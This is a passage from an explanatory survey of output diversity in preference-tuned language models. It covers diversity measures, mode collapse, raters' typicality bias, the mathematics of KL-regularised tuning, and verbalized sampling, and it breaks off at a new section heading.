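# Perceived and actual diversity in the outputs of preference-tuned language models

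## What it means for a model's answers to be varied, and to look varied

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and pick each token partly by chance. The same request therefore produces a different text each time. A reader who asks for a story and gets one cannot tell whether other people who typed the same request got different stories or nearly the same story with the sentences changed.

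Near-repetition is common in short stories written by language models. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story", a thousand times each. Of the 20,000 resulting stories, 51.2% had a lighthouse, 26.5% had the name Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. One of the Gemini stories opens with a lighthouse that signals to the stars instead of guiding ships, and its keeper tends a ball of captured nebula instead of a lamp. Someone who read only that story might well call it original. "Elias" appeared about 900 times more often than in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so the models were not simply copying a habit of novelists. Hamilton and Mimno used small, cheap models, but they observed the same habits in larger models of the same families.

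Perceived diversity is how varied or novel outputs seem to an observer who sees one of them or a small set. The observer can be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that scores or groups outputs in place of a human rater. Actual diversity is measured over many samples, where a sample is one output drawn for a given prompt. The distinct plots, ideas, answers or methods in these samples, with their frequencies, make up the model's repertoire. Actual diversity is how many distinct items the repertoire contains and how evenly they occur, under a stated rule for what counts as the same. When outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable answers, researchers call this mode collapse.

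### How developers train a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models. Their pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 of the run's 56 days. The result is a base model, which continues a text in the manner of whatever came before. It can imitate many kinds of writer, but it is awkward to use because it may respond to a request for a story with a list of further requests.

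Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer prompts. Developers pair each prompt with a good response and continue training on these pairs with the same objective, next-token prediction. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the purpose as following instructions and producing well-formatted responses. The model learns to imitate a target response, usually the only one provided for that prompt.

Preference tuning then trains the model on judgments of which of several outputs is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second model, the reward model, to score answers based on these judgments. They then train the language model to favour answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on triplets, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as a prompt, a better answer and a worse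 one.

People don't have to make the judgments. *Ministral 3* (2026) drew two answers at a time from the model during training and had a reward model rank them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that neither a person nor a model judged 125,000 of the pairs used for Olmo 3. The developers paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and treated the large model's answer as better. For another part of the data, GPT-4.1 picked the better answers. Many training recipes, including Olmo 3's, end with reinforcement learning that uses a fixed rule instead of preferences to check answers, as in arithmetic.

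Chat models' answers tend to be less varied after tuning than before. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares pairs of models on Reddit conversations and reports that the instruction-tuned model in every pair is less diverse in both wording and meaning.

Diversity is a property of a set of answers, while a preference judgment rates one answer or compares two. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, looked at how ecologists, economists and others use the word, and called diversity an irreducible property of a system that no single element has. Suppose one model tells everybody the same excellent story and another tells a hundred equally excellent ones. Their average ratings are the same, so training that raises the average gives the second model no advantage. Showing raters two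 answers side by side changes little, because they have to say which is better, not whether the two are near-copies.

Some methods draw a larger set of answers. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers to each prompt. But according to *WildTrace*, it uses the group to compare each answer's reward with the others' rewards. That comparison does not depend on how similar the answers are.

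Each of a model's answers can be good even when the answers as a group lack variety. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found this in stories written to prompts from a Reddit writing forum. The leading models converged on a generic narrative that was close to individual human stories, but their output lacked the diversity of human authors' stories taken together.

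### Wording, content, and what diversity is made of

Two outputs can differ in wording, notation, format or style (surface diversity), or in what they say or do (content diversity). In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess while they varied the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, the model kept answering Zeus in different phrasings. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) had already seen this difference in an earlier dialogue system. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, they tried adding a technique for making the system's replies less alike, and noted that it varied the wording but not the meaning. For example, the system could now produce "I haven't a clue" as well as "I don't know".

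Surface and content are not always easy to separate. Reif and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and the researcher wondered whether that made the stories similar. The answer depends on what the stories are for, so anyone who reports a count of distinct stories has to decide beforehand what counts as distinct.

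"More diverse" can mean several things. Stirling separates variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items fall across the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are from each other), and argues that each is necessary but none is sufficient. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) reports answers that were fairly varied but poorly balanced. When asked to pick any word, 105 language models gave 816 answers containing 122 different words, but 372 of the answers (46%) were "serendipity". Because the answers come from many models, this is also an instance of homogenisation, the growing similarity of outputs from different models or of works by different people. To illustrate disparity, Stirling gives the example of a community of twenty beetle species, which is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals.

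### The measures

The simplest scores count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n, which Li and colleagues introduced, is the share of a model's n-grams that are different from one another:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Distinct-n is now usually calculated by dividing the number of different n-grams in a text by the total number of n-grams, though Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words. The score takes little compute and detects stock phrases well, but it is known to penalize longer texts. The number of different words in a text grows more slowly than the total, so a long-winded model scores as less diverse than a terse one with the same ideas. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of 0.81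 between word count and the sum of distinct-1 through distinct-4 on summaries of news articles.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a model's own outputs. Each text in the set S is scored against all the others, and Self-BLEU is the average of these scores.

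$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s,\; S \setminus \{s\})$$

A high Self-BLEU means low diversity. Length affects it less, and Shaib and colleagues report a correlation with word count of 0.235. Zhu and colleagues wanted it to detect mode collapse, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites work reporting that Self-BLEU has trouble detecting it. Neither score can recognise a paraphrase, so two texts that express the same idea without sharing phrases count as different. Both scores also treat opposite claims as nearly alike when the phrasing is the same.

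Embeddings are meant to fix that. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, and the network's training places texts of similar meaning close together. With N samples and a distance d between any two embeddings, the mean pairwise distance is

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

Comparing embeddings can show that two differently worded stories are alike, but it can also pick up differences nobody meant to measure. In a pilot, Parikh used the spread of embeddings to look for models with unusual content, and Baidu's ernie-4.5 was the clearest outlier. On inspection, the distance came from verbosity and formatting. When Parikh restricted the models to one word, every answer ernie-4.5 gave was also given by at least one other model.

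Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that an average of distances also has an arithmetical weakness, because it rises less with each added kind. If there are m equally common kinds, with distance 0 within a kind and 1 between kinds, two random samples are on average 1 − 1/m apart. Going from two kinds to four therefore raises the score from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from ten to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 embedding-based measures correctly ranked collections that differed in only one of variety, balance or disparity. They advise against mean pairwise distance, the most popular of the 21. It ordered the collections about half as well on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, though the embedding may be partly responsible, since the measure did better with another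 model.

Friedman and Dieng's own proposal, the Vendi score, starts from a table K of similarities between all pairs of samples, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Divide the table by N and compute its eigenvalues λ, which are never negative and add up to one. Then

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The expression in the brackets is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread over its parts. The score is an effective number, so a score of 5 means that the set is as diverse as five completely dissimilar items. For N samples, it ranges from 1 when they are all identical to N when they are all completely dissimilar. If the samples fall into groups, identical within each group and completely dissimilar across groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the samples. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves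 a more general link between eigenvalues and how common each item is, and uses it to connect the score with the Hill numbers, a family of diversity indices that ecologists use.

The Vendi score reflects variety, balance and disparity together, and in tests by Su and colleagues it was among the better measures, behind Graph Entropy. But the result depends on the similarity function, which the user chooses. If that function compares wording, the score gives an effective number of wordings. The score also doesn't measure quality, so a model that produces varied nonsense scores very well, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using a quality measure alongside it.

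The remaining approach is to count. Fix an equivalence rule, which says when two outputs are the same, sort the samples into classes by it, and report the number of classes. If a share p of the samples falls in each class, the effective number of answers is

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Parikh's rule is an exact match between single words, and even that requires decisions, such as merging plurals with singulars and "t-rex" with "tyrannosaurus". For longer texts, a person or a model has to read and sort the answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both an embedding score and a count of distinct answers based on a trained similarity classifier. A count is the easiest of these numbers to understand and comes closest to what a user means by "different". But it leaves out disparity, since two plots count as two whether they are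 closely related or unrelated. The count also never falls as samples are added, so two models are comparable only at the same number of samples.

### Six stories, two plots

Suppose a model returns these six stories, cut down to eight words each.

| Story | Plot |
|---|---|
| Elias lights the lamp; a distant ship answers. | A |
| Nightly, Mara rings her bell until someone replies. | A |
| An old radio operator finally hears another voice. | A |
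| Tomas flashes mirrors seaward, and strangers flash back. | A |
| A girl returns the fox cub she stole. | B |
| Guilt makes Ivo hand back his neighbour's violin. | B |

In plot A, someone who is alone sends out a signal and eventually gets an answer. In plot B, someone returns something they took.

There are 48 words, and only "a", "the" and "back" occur twice, so distinct-1 is 45/48, or 0.94. No two-word sequence occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 1.00. Standard self-BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so with no two-word matches it is 0, the most diverse value possible. The small overlap is also misleading, because each repeated word is shared between a plot A story and a plot B story.

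Counting plots gives 2. The shares are 4/6 and 2/6, so the entropy is

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.270 + 0.366 \approx 0.637$$

and the effective number is e to that power, about 1.89. It falls short of 2 because plot A is twice as common. An even split would give exactly 2, and five stories against one would give 1.57.

| Measure | These six stories | Six stories with nothing in common |
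|---|---|---|
| distinct-1 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| distinct-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise distance, by plot | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Number of plots | 2 | 6 |
| Effective number of plots | 1.89 | 6 |

The Vendi score can be low or high for the same stories, depending on how similarity is defined. If similarity is 1 for stories that share a plot and 0 for the rest, the score is 1.89 again. If similarity is based on shared two-word sequences, the score is 6. A reader might also think the two plots are half alike, since both are about somebody reaching out to another person. Setting the similarity between them to 0.5 lowers the score from 1.89 to 1.67. This drop reflects disparity, which a plain count of plots doesn't measure.

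Both counts, 2 and 6, depend on the rule used to sort the stories. Someone sorting by object (lamp, bell, radio, mirrors, fox, violin) would count six kinds of story, and would not be wrong if objects were what mattered to them.

### How the appearance and the count come apart

The most ordinary reason outputs look more varied than they are is that the rater sees too few of them. Lighthouses appear in 51.2% of Hamilton and Mimno's 20,000 stories, so two stories drawn at random both contain one only about 26% of the time, but in a sample of ten, at least two do about 99% of the time. Repetition is harder to notice when a model uses its plots equally often. If a model had just fifty equally common plots, a reader of five stories would see five different plots about 81% of the time, and could hardly tell fifty plots from five thousand. The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed often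 drew five to ten outputs to get a feel for a model, which is enough to reveal the repeated lighthouses but not the limit of fifty plots. This gap is the easiest to close, because the rater has made no mistake and only needs to see more outputs.

A rater who has all the samples can still mistake surface variation for variation in content. The six stories above feature a lamp, a bell, a radio and some mirrors, so a reader may think they contain six different ideas. More samples do not fix this, because they add more objects. Automatic scores go wrong in the same way, as distinct-n does on these stories and the embeddings did with ernie-4.5, and a judge model may too. The rater is mistaken only if they were supposed to attend to the plot, so the rule for what counts as the same has to be set before anyone judges the samples.

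Either kind of misjudgment changes the model only if someone trains on it. When a freshness rating or diversity score becomes the training target, training favours whatever raises the number, and a weakness that used to cause an occasional wrong reading starts to shape the outputs. The six stories show that the number may have little to do with content. Distinct-2 is already at its maximum, so training on it would not reward a third plot. Distinct-1 is slightly below its maximum, and a model could close the gap just by finding other words for "a", "the" and "back".

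## How preference ratings narrow what a model writes

Preference tuning can narrow what a model writes even when nobody rewards it for seeming fresh. It rewards the answer that raters call better, so if raters tend to pick the more conventional of two good answers, the model drifts towards convention. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) named this tendency among raters typicality bias and argued that it is a central cause of mode collapse. They measured the bias in preference data and showed mathematically how a mild bias could leave a model with a few stock answers.

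### The taste for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered before, and that they judge easily read text to be truer and better. Zhang and colleagues expected people who rate chatbot answers to do the same. They measured a text's familiarity by the probability that a base model assigns to it, which roughly reflects how typical the text is of what people write.

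Raters may prefer typical answers simply because they are better, though, since factual errors and garbled sentences are also improbable. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and used the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which answer raters found more helpful. The weight on this difference would be zero if typicality did not matter. They estimated it at 0.57 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In their fitted model, an answer's chance of being rated more helpful is 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it is one standard deviation more typical than the other answer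 than when it is one standard deviation less typical. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness statistically, the weights were 0.46 and 0.49.

These are large effects, but correctness is only one part of quality. A clear, complete answer can be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct, and in that case the raters were rewarding clarity. A correctness rating also means little for a joke or a story, where mode collapse matters most. Zhang and colleagues ran a wider check on four preference datasets and found that five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This check did not control for quality, and the ratings in one of the datasets came from GPT-4.

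Judge models now supply many of the preferences that developers train on, so it matters whether they share the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested for it in short stories. They took the copies released from each stage of training for two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had each copy judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. OLMo-2 slightly favoured the more predictable story, even before any tuning. Zephyr showed no such preference. Tuning raised the preference for predictable stories by less than one percentage point in every estimate, and by at most about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The models were small and the study used only ten prompts, but the result suggests that not every judge strongly favours typical writing.

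The wording of the question had a much bigger effect. All the judges could tell a story from a scrambled copy of itself when asked which was "better", but when asked which was "more creative", the tuned judges became unreliable, and one preferred the scrambled copy 87% of the time.

### From a mild preference to a narrow repertoire

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a brake. Developers train the model to earn a high reward but subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the model they started from. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, p_ref(y) the reference model's probability, r(y) the reward and b the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

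$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. Since r equals b ln(e^{r/b}), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\,b\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}$$

Now let Z be the sum of p_ref(y)e^{r(y)/b} over all answers, and define p\*(y) as p_ref(y)e^{r(y)/b}/Z. The values of p\* add up to one, so p\* is a probability distribution too, and the expression becomes

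$$b\ln Z \;-\; b\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The tuned model has no influence on Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible tuned model is therefore p\* itself:

$$p^*(y)\;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

DPO aims at the same optimum.

Typicality bias enters through the reward. Suppose that r(y) = u(y) + a ln p_ref(y), where u is the answer's real quality and a is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. Because e^{(a/b) ln p_ref} is the same as p_ref raised to the power a/b,

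$$p^*(y)\;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+a/b}\;e^{u(y)/b}$$

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out. This leaves the reference model's probabilities raised to a power above one, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

For example, a reference model might give four equally good jokes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a/b is 2, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1. Dividing each cube by 0.1 gives the new probabilities of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01.

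| | Reference model | a/b = 2 | a/b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Joke 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Joke 3 | 0.20 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |
| Joke 4 | 0.10 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| Effective number of jokes | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.19 |
| Chance that two samples are the same joke | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The jokes are no worse than before, so someone who hears only one has no reason to rate the tuned model lower. The amount of narrowing depends only on the ratio of a to b, so the same raters' preferences narrow the output more when developers weaken the penalty. The last column shows the effect of cutting b to a fifth of its earlier value.

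The measured 0.57 cannot stand in for a because it is a weight on the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals about 0.003 on the total. With b at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03. Even this small increase above 1 matters because whole texts differ greatly in probability. If one answer is more probable by 0.1 log units per token, its total lead is 20 log units, and the extra exponent multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.8. The measured bias therefore has a real effect, but at this penalty strength it is far too small to explain a model that tells the same joke every time.

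### Asking for several answers at once

If tuning sharpens the reference model's probabilities without erasing the rarer answers, a different prompt might bring those answers back. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers together with their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A user who needs only one joke can pick from the five at random, weighted by those probabilities.

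The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. When asked for a joke, it gives one particular joke, but when asked for five, it gives a list of different ones. If the model also states a probability for each joke, the list can indicate how common each one should be, and in principle it could reproduce the base model's whole distribution.

The effect can be large for short answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet 100 times to name a US state, it answered California 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it answered California five times and named 20 states in total.

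The creative writing tests used 30 outputs per prompt from each of several models and measured diversity as the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with asking for one output at a time, verbalized sampling raised the average diversity score from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. A judge model rated the quality slightly lower, with the largest drop for stories, from 59.3 to 56.5. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, raised the diversity scores to 18.3, 29.6 and 58.8, which is about 66% of the gain from verbalized sampling for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes.

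Zhang and colleagues also recruited 90 people, 30 for each kind of writing, to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Both outputs in a pair came from the same model, topic and prompting method. The researchers told raters to compare plots for stories, rhythm and imagery for poems, and setup and punchline for jokes. The table shows these ratings beside the same models' embedding scores, which come from a different, larger set of prompts.

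| Outputs | Measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| | Embedding score | 13.4 | 22.2 | 28.2 |
| Stories (DeepSeek-R1) | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| | Embedding score | 24.8 | 41.8 | 49.0 |
| Jokes (Qwen3-235B) | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| | Embedding score | 28.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 |

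Human ratings and embedding scores give the same order for the three methods, so raters do notice the difference when they can see two outputs side by side and know what to compare. For stories, though, asking for a list raised the embedding score by more than two thirds, while raters found the plots hardly more different than before. The listed stories may have varied mostly in wording and setting. The result could also be chance, because each human figure comes from only 30 pairs and one person rated most of them.

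Others have questioned whether the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions and found it no better than a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible ones with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 89.3%. However, coverage does not depend on how often each answer occurs, and the probabilities are meant to represent those frequencies. In the US states test, the probabilities that GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet stated matched how often states appear in a large collection of web pages more closely than equal weights did. Zhang and colleagues call this a proof of concept on a toy task.

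Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a related gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of the calls. They also asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A every time. When asked to describe that distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and between 0.43 and 0.52 when it had to sample, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. In one case, the model favoured its first choice so strongly that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17,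 and the highest available setting was 2.

Describing was easy in those tasks because the prompt stated the distribution. In a fairer test, GPT-4o had to estimate how the public had answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Its error was 0.22 when it described the distribution directly, and 0.46 when it answered as one simulated person after another and Jang and colleagues added up the answers. The model evidently contained more information about the range of opinion than its individual answers showed, which supports the idea that tuning hides variety without destroying it.

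Heavier training may destroy some of a model's ability to answer from different viewpoints. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. As training went on, the models became worse at answering from the other side, even when the prompt told them to. In most of these failures, they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to that side. The effect appeared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training was deliberately one-sided, and further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the ability. Still, the result limits what changing the prompt alone can fix, because a model can't list alternatives it no longer recognises.

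### Narrowing without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective itself can narrow a model, with no need for a taste for the familiar. They start from the same formula for p\* and compare two answers:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/b}$$

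The difference in reward is in an exponent, so small differences have large effects when b is small. With b at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e^10, or about 22,000. A reward model will almost never give two equally good stories exactly the same score. The story with the slightly higher score gets nearly all the probability, whether it scored higher because it was more typical or because the reward model made a small random error.

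When a fixed rule marks answers as right or wrong, two answers often get exactly the same reward. The exponential is then 1, and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Reinforcement learning that reached the ideal outcome would therefore not narrow the choice among correct answers any further, but it also would not make rare correct answers more common relative to the others, however weak the penalty.

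If typicality bias is the main cause, the answers a tuned model gives most often should be those the base model already gave most often, whereas if arbitrary differences in reward are the main cause, the tuned model could end up repeating an answer that the base model rarely gave. The causes can also work together, since typicality bias is one source of the reward differences that a weak penalty magnifies.

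GX-Chen and colleagues' formula also suggests a remedy. Two answers end up equally likely when r + b ln p_ref is the same for both. In the example of the four jokes, the rarest joke needs an extra reward of b ln 4, or about 1.39b, to become as likely as the most common one. Their method adds such bonuses to good answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. In their tests, it increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

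*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and holds that the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that diversity keeps declining without a penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. The formula for p\* is consistent with both accounts, since a very large b keeps the tuned model close to the reference model and a very small b leaves only the answers with the highest reward.

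The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because its value depends on which distribution comes first. The usual penalty is a "reverse" KL, which averages over the tuned model's own answers and so gives little weight to answers the model has stopped giving. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to this feature in cases where the model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. It suggests fitting the model to the ideal distribution with forward KL, which would reward covering all the good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that replacing only the penalty with forward KL does not achieve this, because it also changes the ideal distribution, and the new one can be just as concentrated. The two positions are compatible, because the paper proposes a new objective, while the warning is about adding a new penalty to the old reward.

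### Where in training the variety disappears

Reward cannot explain variety that a model loses before it receives any reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity after each training stage in three versions of Olmo 3. Think reasons at length before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. For each model, they drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 kinds of task and calculated the mean pairwise distance between their embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

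| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preferences. Think was trained on the outputs of just two other models, while Instruct was trained on a broader mix, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference between them. DPO reduced Think's diversity only slightly, perhaps because little remained. Think's diversity rose slightly in its final stage, even without a KL penalty, so the steady decline that *Benefits and Pitfalls* describes is not inevitable.

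Instruct did lose 23 points during DPO, but Olmo 3's preference pairs did not come from human raters. Any human taste for the familiar could have influenced Olmo 3 only through the models that produced or judged the data. Preference tuning can evidently narrow a model even when no person rates its training pairs.

Evidence from other models also suggests that the problem begins before preference training. In OLMo-2, Jang and colleagues found that the average sampling error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. A version of Mistral whose developers describe fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. Additional training does not always cause the problem, since a Qwen model given much more pretraining on code sampled about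 as well as its base model.

The stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study also became more predictable at supervised fine-tuning. The surprise per token of Zephyr's stories, measured with an unrelated base model, fell by 24.9% at that stage, and DPO did not add to the drop. Stories can have more predictable sentences without repeating plots, though. Zhang and colleagues found a steeper later decline with another open family, Tulu 3. When they asked for one output at a time, its diversity score fell from 22.5 for the base model to 5.3 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score after DPO was about 15, or two thirds of the base model's level.

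Karouzos and colleagues' results for story prompts show most clearly how a reader can miss this narrowing, because the stories became more alike as a group even as they improved individually and their vocabulary became more varied. On a length-corrected version of distinct-n, which measures variety in wording, Think's score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80. Over the same training, its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the effective number of different stories among 16 samples, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge model that compared Think's stories with the base model's preferred Think's more than 97% of the time.

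Some of the variety that tuning removes consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on one programming test and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

### Tuned models that vary too much

Tuned models are not narrower in every comparison. Kirk and others reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the diversity of summaries but did not meaningfully change the diversity of answers to instructions. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that some tuned models are over-dispersed, meaning their answers vary more than those of the people they are supposed to represent.

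Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For long answers such as computer programs, they use the average similarity of two answers instead. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the human figure, and it is above 1 if the model's answers are too narrow and below 1 if they are too varied. In the example of the four jokes, the chance of a repeat rose from 0.30 to 0.49, so the ratio relative to the reference model is 1.63.

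Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs resembled each other less than human programmers' solutions did. Some of that extra variety may be superficial, because the study compared the structure of the code, and programs with different structures can use the same method. The study also compared the models with people rather than with their own base versions, so a model could have lost much of its variety in tuning and still have been more varied than human programmers.

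When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on human answers, the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. Karouzos and colleagues found large losses of diversity at the same kind of training stage, but with different data. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the spread of answers in its training data. That spread is wide if the data contain many people's answers to a question, and narrow if they contain one answer per prompt or answers from only two models.

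Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that closely fits human answers therefore cannot be much less or much more varied than those answers. Preference tuning has no such guarantee because it moves the model toward p\* rather than the human distribution. If biased rewards or a weak penalty make p\* narrow, collecting more ratings of the same kind will only bring the model closer to that narrow target.

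## What people see when asked how varied a set of texts is

Preference ratings do not measure variety, so a more direct approach is to show people a whole set of texts and ask how varied it is. Their answers are hard to check because a set of texts has no correct diversity score. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, addressed this problem by controlling how varied the sets were, which let them test whether people's ratings, or an automatic score, rose and fell with that variety.

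### Sets made varied or narrow on purpose

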